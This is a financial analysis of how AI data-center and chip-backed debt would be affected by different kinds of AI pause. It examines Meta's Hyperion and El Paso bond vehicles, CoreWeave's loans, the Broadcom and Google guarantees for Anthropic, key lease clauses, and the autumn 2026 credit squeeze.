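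The design depends on the guaranteed floor staying above the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Data Centers* (2026), a set of lecture slides, describes the guaranteed amounts as large enough to pay off the bonds. According to MTS, Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan also found that the floor exceeds the debt on every date when it could matter.

Lenders still have reason to worry because the guarantee applies only if "certain other conditions are met", and Meta's filing does not list them. Beignet sold its bonds privately, under rules that do not require yearly reports to the US securities regulator. Only qualified investors can see the documents containing the full lease, the guarantee schedule and the lenders' rights. Nobody else can confirm that the guarantee would apply if Meta ended a lease because of a government order rather than a business decision.

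The guarantee also depends on Meta's ability to pay, and Hyperion is a small part of what Meta has promised. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $183 billion of leases that had not started and $238 billion of other commitments it could not cancel. Together these were about seven times its outstanding bonds, though they are spread over many years. A long pause could make much of the capacity Meta has committed to useless at the same time. It would also lower the price of data centers, so Meta would owe the most on its guarantees while it was also paying for other idle sites.

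Meta has recorded no liability for the Hyperion guarantee because it considers a payment "not probable". If a pause made Meta look likely to leave Hyperion in 2033, it might have to record a liability of several billion dollars years before paying anything. That could make new borrowing more expensive, though it would not be a default.

S&P rated Beignet's bonds A+, one step below Meta, and investors demanded about 1.2 percentage points more interest on them than on Meta's ordinary bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that this adds up to $5.7 billion in extra interest over the life of the debt.

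### The El Paso campus

In July 2026 Meta used nearly the same arrangement for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock's funds took an 80 percent stake, and a vehicle called Sopaipilla issued the bonds. The terms below come mainly from Meta's announcement (2026) and its earlier filing on Hyperion.

| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the other 80 percent | Blue Owl funds | BlackRock funds |
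| Borrowing vehicle | Beignet | Sopaipilla |
| Development cost | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| Debt | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Final repayment | May 2049 | November 2048 |
| Guaranteed floor at the start | About $28 billion | About $13 billion |
| Length of each lease term | Four years | Four years |
| First date Meta could leave | 2033 | About 2032 |

In both deals the guaranteed floor starts slightly above the debt. The El Paso debt is about 89 percent of the development cost, so if the campus's value fell more than about 11 percent below that cost, it would be worth less than the debt. As at Hyperion, the lenders rely on Meta to cover the difference.

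Investors asked for a higher return on the El Paso bonds than on Beignet's. Bankers marketed the El Paso bonds at about 2.875 percentage points above US government debt, according to Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Kicks Off $12.3 Billion Bond Sale for Meta Data Center* (2026), while Beignet had paid 2.25 points. Capacity's *Meta’s $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) reported that investors wanted yields above 7 percent. Fitch still expected to rate the bonds AA-, and S&P gave them a preliminary A+, according to The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre*. The higher return may reflect the amount of similar debt on sale as well as doubts about the project.

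Holding both bonds does little to spread an investor's risk, because both depend on money Meta owes. When S&P later changed its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for both vehicles. The two guarantees together start at about $41 billion. Meta held about $77 billion of cash equivalents and securities in March 2026, so it could have paid both in full, but it may have less to spare by 2032.

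### A longer chain: OpenAI, Oracle, developers and banks

At Hyperion, the company that uses the computers also owes the rent. At other sites, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle pays a developer rent for the building, and the developer pays its banks. Under Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, Oracle agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the buildings and power equipment would cost about $59 billion and the computing equipment about $126 billion.

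The contracts between OpenAI, Oracle and the developers are not public, so the following amounts are invented. Suppose that each year, for one site, OpenAI owes Oracle $10 billion, Oracle owes the developer $1.5 billion in rent, and the developer owes its banks $1.2 billion. Ignoring running costs, the developer's coverage ratio (rent divided by debt payments) is 1.25.

A halt on running advanced models would cut off OpenAI's income from customers, which is the first link in this chain. If OpenAI could then pay only half of what it owed, Oracle would lose $5 billion a year. The developer would lose nothing yet, because Oracle would still owe $1.5 billion in rent, so the developer's ratio would stay at 1.25.

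Oracle would be the next to pay. It could use income from its software and other cloud customers, or borrow, but it has much less financial room than Meta. It raised roughly $43 billion of debt in its 2026 fiscal year, according to Capacity. S&P downgraded Oracle in July, citing its AI spending and its dependence on a few customers. A halt would hurt one of the largest of those customers, and Oracle would also have paid for chips that were earning little.

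If Oracle stopped paying too, the developer's coverage ratio would fall from 1.25 to zero. The developer could then pay its debt only from its reserves, any guarantee and any new money its owners chose to put in. Once those ran out, the banks could take over the building, but they would need a new tenant while the most obvious candidates were under the same ban.

The banks' greatest risk in this chain is that Oracle stops paying rent. A failure by the developer alone would be less serious, because a well-written lease survives when lenders seize a building, and Oracle would pay its rent to the new owner.

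A training cap would strain the same link more slowly, by reducing OpenAI's revenue and fundraising. A construction ban would leave the developer without rent to pay its banks, even if OpenAI and Oracle were both doing well.

Investors distinguish between a hyperscaler's direct lease and its guarantee of another tenant's rent. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, compares two projects by the same sponsor. At Beacon Point in Texas, a highly rated hyperscaler rented the space directly. At River Bend in Louisiana, a hyperscaler guaranteed the rent of a tenant with no credit rating. Investors accepted about 0.2 percentage points less interest on Beacon Point. The firm warns that timing and construction terms may explain part of the difference. Such a small gap suggests investors trusted the guarantee almost as much as a direct lease.

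### The clauses that decide who pays

Most data center leases are private, so the best public evidence of their terms comes from law firms' guides. Clifford Chance, which advised on Hyperion and on an Oracle-backed campus in Michigan, has a guide that recommends lease terms to developers who want a good credit rating, but powerful tenants may have refused some of those terms. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) says that aggressive termination rights have been giving way to more balanced terms, which suggests that some older leases are easier for tenants to terminate.

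The basic protection for bondholders is a rent that does not depend on how much the tenant uses the building. Clifford Chance recommends an "absolute triple-net" lease, in which the tenant also pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance. Under such a lease, the tenant owes the same rent even if its AI revenue falls. In rare cases, American courts excuse a tenant when a new law destroys the whole purpose of a lease. Oracle or Meta would have trouble making that argument if it could still legally use the building for ordinary cloud services or smaller AI models.

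**Force majeure** clauses excuse a party when an event outside its control prevents it from meeting its obligations. Depending on how the lease defines such events, they might cover a government order, but probably not a limit that laboratories agreed to among themselves. Many of these clauses also do not excuse a party from paying money it owes, since a ban on running a model does not prevent a company from paying rent.

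The greater danger to lenders is a force majeure clause that lets the tenant end the lease after a long interruption. Clifford Chance accepts that some leases may allow this, but only for the affected part of a site, and says a tenant who leaves early should pay a fee based on the outstanding debt. That fee could let a lender get its money back even if a pause lasted long enough to end the lease. If the lease doesn't require one, a two-year pause could do much more damage than two separate one-year pauses.

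A **change-in-law** clause determines who bears the cost when a new statute or regulation affects a contract. It might require the tenant to keep paying full rent despite the change, or it might reduce the rent or let either side end the lease if the tenant could no longer legally use the building as planned. This could be the most important clause in the lease during a pause, yet Clifford Chance's list of the terms that most affect a bond's rating covers power shortages, service failures and landlord default but not changes in law. Lenders may have dealt with legal changes elsewhere in their contracts, or they may not have thought a halt likely enough to negotiate over.

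Power clauses could matter if a government enforced a pause by restricting electricity. Clifford Chance recommends that a cut in grid power reduce the rent in proportion, up to a cap, without letting the tenant leave. Because its coverage ratio is thin, Beignet could absorb a 5 percent reduction if Hyperion's lease allowed one, but a 15 percent reduction would leave it short of its debt payments. The guide also describes a way to avoid such a shortfall, in which the tenant pays full rent, the lenders take what they are due, and the tenant gets its discount from whatever is left.

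**Early termination for convenience** lets a tenant leave simply because it no longer wants the space. Clifford Chance calls this "a non-starter from a ratings perspective". Hyperion's four-year exits come close to it, so the bonds needed Meta's guarantee. A developer whose tenant had similar exits but gave no guarantee would face the full effect of a pause at the next renewal date.

Unfinished sites have the weakest protection. Leases often set a completion deadline, and missing it can allow the tenant to cancel. Cleary Gottlieb warns that delays from outside causes can let the tenant cancel and can also put a hyperscaler's guarantee at risk. In some of the riskier deals Clifford Chance describes, the hyperscaler's support begins only when rent does, so a construction ban could prevent both from ever starting.

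Suppose a developer promised to deliver a data center in December 2027, and the tenant could cancel the lease if delivery was more than six months late. A one-year construction ban would push the project past that limit unless the lease allowed extra time for delays caused by government orders. A tenant that still needed the space would probably agree to wait. But if a training cap had left the tenant with more computing capacity than it needed, it could cancel, and the lenders would have a claim on a half-built data center with no tenant obligated to pay rent.

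Hyperion is better protected at this stage than most projects. Meta is both the developer and the future tenant, and it bears the risk of delays and cost overruns, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's slides. But interest on Beignet's full debt is about $1.8 billion a year, and Meta does not owe rent until 2029. Until then, the interest has to come from money that investors have already provided or promised. If a ban delayed the opening by two years, someone would have to provide about $3.6 billion more. Meta would most likely pay, but it is unclear from the public terms whether it must cover a delay ordered by a government.

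## Loans secured on chips and guarantees from suppliers

Hyperion's lenders can wait until 2049 for their money because buildings last for decades and Meta has promised to cover a fall in value. Chips lose value much faster, so lenders who finance them usually want full repayment within about five years. Many of these loans also go to neoclouds and laboratories with far less income than Meta. If a pause lasted long enough to exhaust any borrowers' contracts and reserves, those who borrowed against chips would probably run out first.

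### How CoreWeave borrows against chips

CoreWeave relies on delayed-draw term loans, which let it take the money in stages as it installs equipment. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* explains how they work:

1. A customer commits to renting computing capacity for several years.
2. CoreWeave places the contract in a subsidiary.
3. The subsidiary borrows to buy chips and other equipment, up to a limit based on their purchase price.
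4. The subsidiary pledges the equipment and the contract income to the lenders, and its parent pledges the shares in it. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can take it over or sell the chips.
5. The customer's payments repay the loan, and CoreWeave keeps what is left.

The lenders also require a cash reserve, and CoreWeave itself usually guarantees repayment.

In May 2024, CoreWeave arranged a $7.5 billion loan of this kind. The investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar led the loan, and the other lenders included the Canadian pension manager CDPQ and funds managed by BlackRock, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $7.5 Billion Debt Financing Facility* (2024). CoreWeave still owed about $5 billion on it at the end of 2025 and must repay each amount it draws within five years.

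Newer loans have mostly been cheaper. In March 2026, CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion loan, the first of its kind to receive an investment-grade rating. The loan is non-recourse, so the lenders have little claim on CoreWeave if the subsidiary that borrowed the money cannot pay. They accepted a low interest rate anyway because they trusted the customer. The customer is probably Meta, according to *The AI Infrastructure Cycle Got an Investment-Grade Rating* on the investment blog abhcm.

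| CoreWeave loan | Maximum size | Approximate yearly cost | Customer contracts behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | $2.3 billion | 15% | Last as long as the loan |
| May 2024 | $7.5 billion | 10% | Last as long as the loan |
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | 6% | Last as long as the loan |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | 8% | Last as long as the loan |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | 9% | Average about three years |

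(The costs of the May and August 2026 loans are estimates that assume the same benchmark interest rate as the March loan.)

Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to Schmedders. That reliance might help the lenders in a halt on running advanced models, because Microsoft could keep paying from its other businesses. But at the end of 2025, no customer accounted for more than 35 percent of CoreWeave's contracted future revenue, down from 85 percent a year earlier. This makes CoreWeave safer against the loss of one customer, but not necessarily against a pause, because nine of the ten leading model developers use it and a halt would hit all of them at once.

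### When the loan outlasts the contract

Before August 2026, CoreWeave's lenders could expect customer contracts to last until the loan was repaid. That month, CoreWeave (2026) announced a $2.6 billion loan that lasts about five years but depends on contracts that average about three. The lenders are relying on customers still wanting to rent the chips for about the last two years of the loan.

They charged for that risk. Bankers first offered the loan at 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate, but it closed at 5.5, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). That was one point more than CoreWeave had agreed to pay in May.

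Suppose CoreWeave draws the full $2.6 billion at 9 percent interest and repays it in five equal yearly payments of about $670 million. If every contract ended after exactly three years, CoreWeave would then still owe about $1.2 billion, or 45 percent of the original loan. The real repayment schedule may differ, and real contracts would not all end on the same day.

Suppose the chips bring in $1.2 billion a year and cost $300 million a year to run. The remaining $900 million is about 1.35 times the yearly debt payment, the lowest coverage ratio the loan allows. If new customers paid 20 percent less for three-year-old chips, revenue would drop to $960 million and the ratio to just under 1. CoreWeave would have to find money elsewhere to make the full payment.

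If nobody rented the chips, the lenders might have to sell them. Suppose the equipment originally cost $3.25 billion. It would have to sell for about 36 percent of that to pay off the loan. If chips lost value evenly over six years, they would still be worth half their original price, more than enough to repay the loan. If they were worth only a fifth, a sale would raise $650 million and leave CoreWeave to cover more than $500 million under its guarantee.

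The risk of default therefore depends heavily on when a pause begins. The contracts are reportedly "take-or-pay", which means customers owe the money whether or not they use the machines. The customers are said to include Anthropic and two trading firms, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading. If a one-year halt began in the loan's second year, the trading firms could pay from their trading profits and Anthropic from its reserves, unless their contracts excused them from paying. If the same halt began in the fourth year, most of the contracts would have expired. CoreWeave could then default even if every customer had paid everything it owed, because it would need new customers when few companies could legally use the chips for advanced AI.

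A borrower can also default without missing a payment. From the end of 2026 at the latest, the August loan requires a coverage ratio of at least 1.35, so a fall to 1.2 would break its terms even if CoreWeave could still pay. Lenders could then demand changes to the loan or early repayment. According to abhcm, one older CoreWeave loan lets the company fix a failed test by adding its own money, but since late October 2026 it can do so for no more than three months in a row. A year-long pause could use up that option. Lenders might still waive the test if they expected the pause to end soon, because seizing idle chips would do them little good.

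The same blog reports that, under the March 2026 loan, the subsidiary would be in default if certain events damaged its main customer contract, even if the chips were still valuable. A government order that let the customer cancel might be such an event.

### How much CoreWeave's own guarantee is worth

CoreWeave's guarantee would help if one subsidiary ran short of money while the others did well, but in a general halt several could need help at once. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had $2.24 billion of unrestricted cash and $25.15 billion of debt. It had lost $740 million in the previous three months, when net interest equaled about a quarter of its revenue.

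CoreWeave also depends on new borrowing. At the end of 2025, about half of its debt was due within two years. It had signed another $38.5 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers. A pause that frightened lenders could leave it unable to replace old loans or buy chips for the new sites, even if its existing customers kept paying in full.

CoreWeave has some protection from its chip supplier, Nvidia, which agreed in September 2025 to a $6.3 billion deal to buy CoreWeave's unsold data center capacity through early 2032, according to Chicago Booth. If Nvidia spent that money evenly, CoreWeave would receive about $1 billion a year. In early 2026, CoreWeave's interest alone was running at more than $2 billion a year. The deal could therefore make up for the loss of a few customers, but it could not replace most of CoreWeave's revenue during a long halt.

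### The chips that Anthropic rents

Unlike CoreWeave, which buys chips for many customers, the $35 billion vehicle that Apollo and Blackstone financed in June 2026 buys them only for Anthropic. The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs and the chip company Broadcom helps produce. The Financial Times estimated that the money would buy about a million TPUs, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*.

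Anthropic had no credit rating, so the arrangers divided the debt into layers and asked Broadcom to protect the senior ones. Banks bought about $6 billion of senior notes that pay one percentage point above US government rates, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. Other institutions bought $24 billion of senior notes that yield 5.75 percent. Investors in the $4.5 billion junior layer get 8.5 percent but no protection from Broadcom. Apollo's structured finance business put in the last $800 million as the vehicle's owner, so it takes losses first.

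Broadcom has to pay only if Anthropic stops meeting its obligations and the chips then sell for too little to repay the senior notes, as 张 explained in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The vehicle has to repay the notes in full over five years, so Broadcom's exposure should shrink each year.

Suppose the vehicle repays the senior notes evenly and Anthropic stops paying after two years, when $18 billion is still owed on them. If the chips sold for 40 percent of their original price, they would raise $14 billion and Broadcom would owe the remaining $4 billion. If they sold for 10 percent, Broadcom would owe $14.5 billion. In both cases, the senior lenders would be repaid in full if Broadcom paid, and the junior lenders would get nothing from the sale.

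A short pause might not lead to a sale. The vehicle needs roughly $7 billion a year from Anthropic to make payments on the senior notes, and Anthropic's reserves could cover that for years. The money could still stop if the lease excused Anthropic from paying or if Anthropic chose to default.

On October 26, Blackstone and three banks announced a larger deal than the one in June, with $63 billion of financing to buy more Broadcom equipment and rent it to Anthropic (Duprey, 2026, *Wall Street’s New $63 Billion AI Deal Reveals a Risk*). Deliveries start in 2027. Broadcom promised to support the equipment's resale value by an amount equal to the senior debt, according to *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底* (杨). The companies did not disclose that amount, but Wallstreetcn had put it at $42 billion when banks began selling the deal earlier that month.

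Together the two vehicles have $98 billion of planned financing, nearly three times the total for chip-secured loans on Hepp's map of AI debt, though much of it may not yet be drawn. Lending against chips is growing so quickly that a pause in 2028 could affect far more of it than a pause today.

### Wrong-way risk

Wrong-way risk is the danger that a guarantor will be weakest when lenders need it to pay. Hepp thinks Broadcom's guarantee has this weakness, and he compares Broadcom to the bond insurers that backed complex debt before the 2008 financial crisis. Broadcom earns much of its money from AI chips, so a collapse in demand for them would reduce both its income and the resale value of the chips it has guaranteed.

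A halt on running advanced models could trigger this, because laboratories would have little reason to order more chips. If Anthropic also defaulted on its leases, the vehicles would have to sell used chips in a market with few buyers, and Broadcom would have to cover the shortfall while its own sales were falling.

At the start of May 2026, Broadcom had $19.6 billion of cash and $66.7 billion of debt, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). If the October guarantee is about $42 billion, the two guarantees initially cover about $72 billion of debt. Suppose a halt came when half of the guaranteed debt was left, Anthropic defaulted on both leases, and selling the chips raised $10 billion. Broadcom would owe $26 billion under the guarantees, more than the cash it had in May.

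But Broadcom has a large software business that a pause would not directly affect. In the quarter to May, software earned $5.6 billion before certain shared costs, a rate of about $22 billion a year. Broadcom also spent $14.6 billion on dividends and share buybacks in six months, and it could stop both. With its cash, software income and perhaps some new borrowing, it could probably pay $26 billion over a year or two.

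Broadcom's other commitments make this less certain. According to The Decoder, it has committed to $128 billion of purchases through 2028, nearly all reportedly linked to Google's chips. If a pause stopped laboratories from taking those chips, Broadcom might have to pay for new equipment it could not sell while also covering losses on used equipment. Its ability to honor the guarantees could then depend on whether Google let it delay or cancel its orders. The senior notes would probably still be much safer than the junior notes, but less safe than they look when Broadcom's chip sales are booming.

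This risk is likely to grow. Broadcom wants its platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028, according to Apollo (2026). The June deal carried about $30 billion of guaranteed debt for roughly one gigawatt. At that rate, guarantees for 20 gigawatts would total about $600 billion, though nobody has committed to that. SiliconANGLE reported that Broadcom's management forecast on a September earnings call that AI revenue would double to $115 billion over the next year and double again the year after. Management also said on the call that it was considering more resale guarantees for two AI laboratories. If both happen, AI will account for a larger share of Broadcom's income and liabilities.

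Nvidia has a similar conflict, since a pause could leave it buying CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity just as its own chip sales fell. Campbell and Pau, reporting for The Information, called Broadcom's guarantee the bigger gamble because Nvidia has much more money.

### Google's promises to pay the rent

Google protects lenders to some of the buildings that house Anthropic's chips, as Broadcom does for lenders who paid for the chips themselves. Google has backed leases at ten projects and could owe up to $44 billion if every tenant defaulted, according to The Decoder, but it records only $815 million of that as a liability. Many of the projects' developers are former cryptocurrency miners that already had access to large amounts of electricity.

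Projects with Google's support pay a median interest rate of 7.1 percent, against 9.3 percent for neoclouds that use Nvidia chips. The gap suggests that lenders value Google's support highly, although the projects may differ in other ways.

They have good reason to value Google's guarantee. Google would lose cloud revenue in a halt, including payments from Anthropic, in which it owns about 14 percent. But it could still earn money from advertising and cut its own spending on new data centers. The full $44 billion is less than Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, and after a default Google would normally pay the rent over many years. The guarantee therefore carries some wrong-way risk, but a pause would be much less likely to leave Google unable to pay.

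Lenders should worry more about whether Google would have to pay. In November 2026, Google agreed to back Anthropic's leases on three buildings in Hawesville, Kentucky, which should bring the developer TeraWulf about $19 billion over 20 years. According to *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026), Google cannot walk away from a lease during the first six years of coverage as long as its chips in the building can draw at least half the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment. A halt that left the chips installed and connected would probably not release Google, but an order to remove them, cut off their power or stop their delivery might release it.

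Some of Google's older promises of support would not help lenders during a construction ban. At several sites rented by the cloud company Fluidstack, the support begins only when the data center is running and the lease has started, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *The AI infrastructure financing loop* (Djouad, 2026).

### What a pause would do to chip prices

If the guarantees failed, lenders would have to rely on the chips themselves. Hepp warns that nobody yet knows what a used AI chip is worth, and if several laboratories defaulted together, the sale of many chips at once could push prices down.

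Evidence from 2026, such as FactSet's finding that older chips were holding their value, is fairly encouraging for lenders, but it comes from a market with a shortage of computing power. CoreWeave also said customers often paid higher prices for its shorter contracts. A pause could end the shortage or make it worse, depending on what it banned.

**A halt on running advanced models** would do the most damage. Owners could still rent out chips for smaller models, scientific work or financial trading, but these uses probably could not replace the lost demand. Anthropic's TPUs might be especially hard to sell, because the most obvious buyer is Google, which might want them if Anthropic alone failed but would have idle chips of its own in a general halt.

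How far prices fell would depend on how long buyers expected the halt to last. For example, a server that could earn $100,000 this year and a quarter less each following year would earn about $305,000 before wearing out after five years. A one-year halt starting now would remove the first year's income, which is 33 percent of the total, and a two-year halt would remove 57 percent.

These losses would be smaller if chipmakers also stopped releasing better chips. Old chips earn less each year largely because customers can rent newer ones. If nothing better came out during the one-year halt, the server might still earn $100,000 in the first year afterward. Its lifetime income would then fall by only about 10 percent.

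**A ban on making or selling new chips** would probably raise the value of existing ones, as long as people could still use them. Customers who wanted more computing would have to bid for machines already in service. CoreWeave could find it easier to renew contracts, and lenders could recover more by selling the chips. Broadcom and Nvidia would lose sales, but they would also be less likely to have to pay on their guarantees, because the chips behind them would be worth more.

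The effects of **a ban on new data centers** are harder to judge. It would make finished buildings and their power connections more valuable, but factories would keep producing chips with fewer places to put them. Owners might replace old chips with new ones that do more work for the same electricity. A neocloud with a finished site could do well, but a lender with three-year-old chips and no building to run them in might have to sell them at a low price. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would push chip prices down further by restricting exports, which would leave more new chips in the United States and prevent lenders from selling used ones to some foreign buyers.

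**A training cap** would lower chip prices only if laboratories freed more computing capacity than customers wanted. Loans that outlast the contracts backing them, such as CoreWeave's August loan, would then be most at risk.

If lenders expected a halt to end within a year, they could let borrowers postpone payments and keep the chips until customers returned, rather than sell at the bottom of the market. Waiting would use up some of the chips' short working lives, and someone would have to pay for the building in the meantime. Only lenders who did not urgently need cash could wait.

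## What the credit squeeze of autumn 2026 showed

In autumn 2026, many lenders stopped financing AI data centers on the terms they had accepted that spring. There was no industry-wide halt to AI, and customers kept paying for computing. The episode is therefore good evidence of how quickly new funding can dry up and which borrowers suffer first, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if existing payments stopped.

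### Falling prices, failed refinancing and default

News reports about the squeeze often ran together three kinds of trouble.

A fall in a bond's price hurts the investor who holds it. CoreWeave sold bonds in June 2026 that yielded 9.675 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Suppose a $1,000 bond pays that rate and has six years left. If investors start to demand a 15 percent return, it will sell for about $800. The company still owes $96.75 a year and $1,000 at the end.

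A **failure to refinance** means a borrower cannot replace a loan when it falls due, or cannot afford the new rate. Yields on the best-rated data center bonds rose from under 5 percent in early 2026 to nearly 7 percent in October, a Morgan Stanley strategist said in 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), a Chinese report on lenders' growing reluctance to finance AI debt.

Suppose a developer has a $1.2 billion loan at 5 percent interest. It pays $60 million a year in interest and has $75 million a year left after running costs to cover it, so its debt service coverage ratio is 1.25. If it has to replace the loan at 7 percent, its interest rises to $84 million and the ratio drops to 0.89. A long lease fixes the rent, so the developer cannot raise it. To get back to 1.25, it would have to borrow only about $860 million and ask its owners for the other $340 million.

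A **default** is a broken promise to a lender, usually a missed payment. Low bond prices can lead to default by making new borrowing expensive, since a company that cannot afford new loans may be unable to repay its old ones. But this can take years, and a company that has no debt falling due and needs no new money can ignore its bond price in the meantime.

### New borrowing slowed first

Worldwide sales of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to about $23 billion in September, according to Morgan Stanley figures that 高 reported in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来* for Wallstreetcn. No company sold investment-grade AI bonds in the US market that month.

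The 80 percent drop overstates the change because it compares the busiest month of the year with the second-quietest. Companies had borrowed about $52 billion a month on average since January, so September's total was a little under half the usual amount. They had also borrowed early, raising $466 billion by the end of September, more than twice the total for all of 2025.

Morgan Stanley expected borrowing to pick up again and did not think capital had run short. It blamed the slowdown on heavy borrowing earlier in the year, a sharp rise in interest rates, and trouble getting permits, power and political support for new sites. The bank earns fees from arranging this kind of debt, so it had an incentive to be optimistic. Even so, its point about politics suggests that fear of construction limits can slow borrowing before any national ban exists.

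Since the summer, banks had been having trouble with construction loans, which they often make expecting to sell them or replace them with bonds. By early August, large banks had spent months looking for buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on data centers leased to Oracle, according to a Financial Times report cited by 董 in *AI基建债成了烫手山芋？*. In September, the going price for an $18 billion loan for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico was 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 吳 (2026) in *AI債務市場急凍*. Selling the whole loan at that price would have cost the banks $1.6 billion to $2 billion.

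Banks that cannot sell old loans have less room to make new ones. A lending executive at a large European bank said the bank was close to its limit and that selling debt or passing on the risk could take five months, 金融界 reported. Some insurers that usually take on part of the risk had said months earlier that they were at or near their own limits. So developers can lose access to bank loans when bond investors become nervous, even if the banks have not lost any money.

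### CoreWeave's bonds fell in October

CoreWeave had little trouble raising money until shortly before its bonds fell. In June, the developer Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7 percent for a data center that CoreWeave would use, down from 10 percent the previous November, according to Stan (2026) in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*. In mid-September, CoreWeave itself launched a $3 billion sale of bonds that buyers could exchange for shares, according to Hess (2026) in *CoreWeave launches US$3 billion bond sale amid growing revenue, debt*.

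On October 13 and 14, investors sold CoreWeave's existing bonds so heavily that their yields rose above 15 percent. The company's shares fell about 15.5 percent on the second day, according to Phillips and Peck (2026) in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*. Investors commonly call a bond distressed when it yields at least ten percentage points more than government debt. Ten-year US government bonds were yielding a little over 5 percent, so CoreWeave's bonds were roughly at that threshold.

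Phillips and Peck could not identify a clear trigger. A high inflation figure had pushed up government bond yields that morning, but they fell back by the end of the day. Rising interest rates can explain only part of CoreWeave's trouble. The average yield on investment-grade technology bonds had risen about 1.4 percentage points in a year, while CoreWeave's had risen more than five points in four months. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that the market was behaving irrationally.

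The price of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, also rose. Swaps on CoreWeave's debt cost about 12 percent a year, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). At that price, insuring $10 million of debt costs $1.2 million a year. The price was still about 12 percent in late November, according to Furman. Oracle's was about 3 percent, roughly four times what it had been a year earlier.

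These prices imply a rough chance of default. If lenders recover 40 percent of their money after a default, a common assumption, the seller of the insurance loses 60 cents on each dollar insured. A price of 12 percent a year would then cover a default risk of about 20 percent a year, or 63 percent over five years. The same calculation for Oracle gives 5 percent a year and 22 percent over five years. The true chances are probably lower, because sellers also want a profit for taking the risk.

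High yields cost CoreWeave money only when it borrows again. For every $10 billion it borrowed at 15 percent instead of 9.675 percent, it would pay about $530 million more interest a year. That is nearly 4 percent of its annualized third-quarter revenue, which had grown 168 percent to $3.66 billion for the quarter. CoreWeave could have paid that much extra on one loan, but it owed $35.6 billion at the end of June and needed much more to finish its planned sites. In November it ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

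### Doubts spread to Meta and Oracle

On October 28, Bloomberg reported that PIMCO had sold about half of two large holdings, originally about $18 billion in bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus and $10 billion in bonds for an Oracle data center in Michigan. PIMCO sold while prices were still high, according to 杨 in *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*. It sold about $3 billion of the Hyperion bonds six to eight months after buying them, when they were trading above face value.

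PIMCO's sales therefore suggest that it had decided it held too much of this debt while others still wanted to buy it, and they are poor evidence of panic. The Michigan bonds later fell from 98.7 cents on the dollar to about 88, so some of those buyers probably had paper losses. PIMCO also declined to lend to several other AI projects, including Project Jupiter, but it bought $4 billion of debt from SpaceX, which was expanding its AI business.

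On October 30, S&P changed its outlooks on Meta and on the Hyperion and El Paso vehicles from stable to negative. S&P kept Meta's rating at AA-, but the new outlook meant it might lower the rating within two years. It expected Meta's capital spending to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027, and its debt to rise from about 0.1 times yearly earnings in 2025 to more than 1, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). Even then, Meta would have little debt for its size. S&P was worried mainly about future spending, which Meta could still cut.

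By mid-November, companies that supply the AI boom had lost $4.2 trillion in stock market value since June, according to Schmedders. Falling share prices make it harder for borrowers to repay debt by selling new shares, though they don't directly cause losses for lenders. SB Energy, a data center developer owned mostly by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, put its first public share sale on hold. It needed $174 billion to deliver what it had promised customers and had not yet finished any data centers, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Three other AI infrastructure companies, Elice, Firmus and Nscale, also had trouble with planned share sales. Anthropic was still able to price its shares on November 18.

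### Who could still borrow

Elon Musk said on October 25 that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money to companies without substantial income outside AI data centers, according to *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley 2026). Musk runs SpaceX, which competes with those companies and had just borrowed heavily to buy chips. He was right about which borrowers were in trouble, but he exaggerated how completely lenders had cut them off.

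| Borrower | When in 2026 | Borrowing | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | September | £4.25 billion of bonds | Investment grade |
| SoftBank | September | About $10 billion of bonds | Speculative grade |
| SpaceX | By late October | $40 billion for chips | Investment grade |
| Volta, a neocloud | October | $5 billion loan | Yield above 11% |
| Nebius, a neocloud | By late October | Short-term loan from Citi | Due in 364 days |
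| CoreWeave | Late November | Multibillion-dollar loan, still in preparation | About 7%, with Meta's support |

Lenders were still willing to finance CoreWeave's chips if they could look to a strong customer, Meta, for repayment. CoreWeave's own unsecured bonds were yielding about 15 percent when banks began preparing a new loan on those terms, according to Ehsan (2026) in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*.

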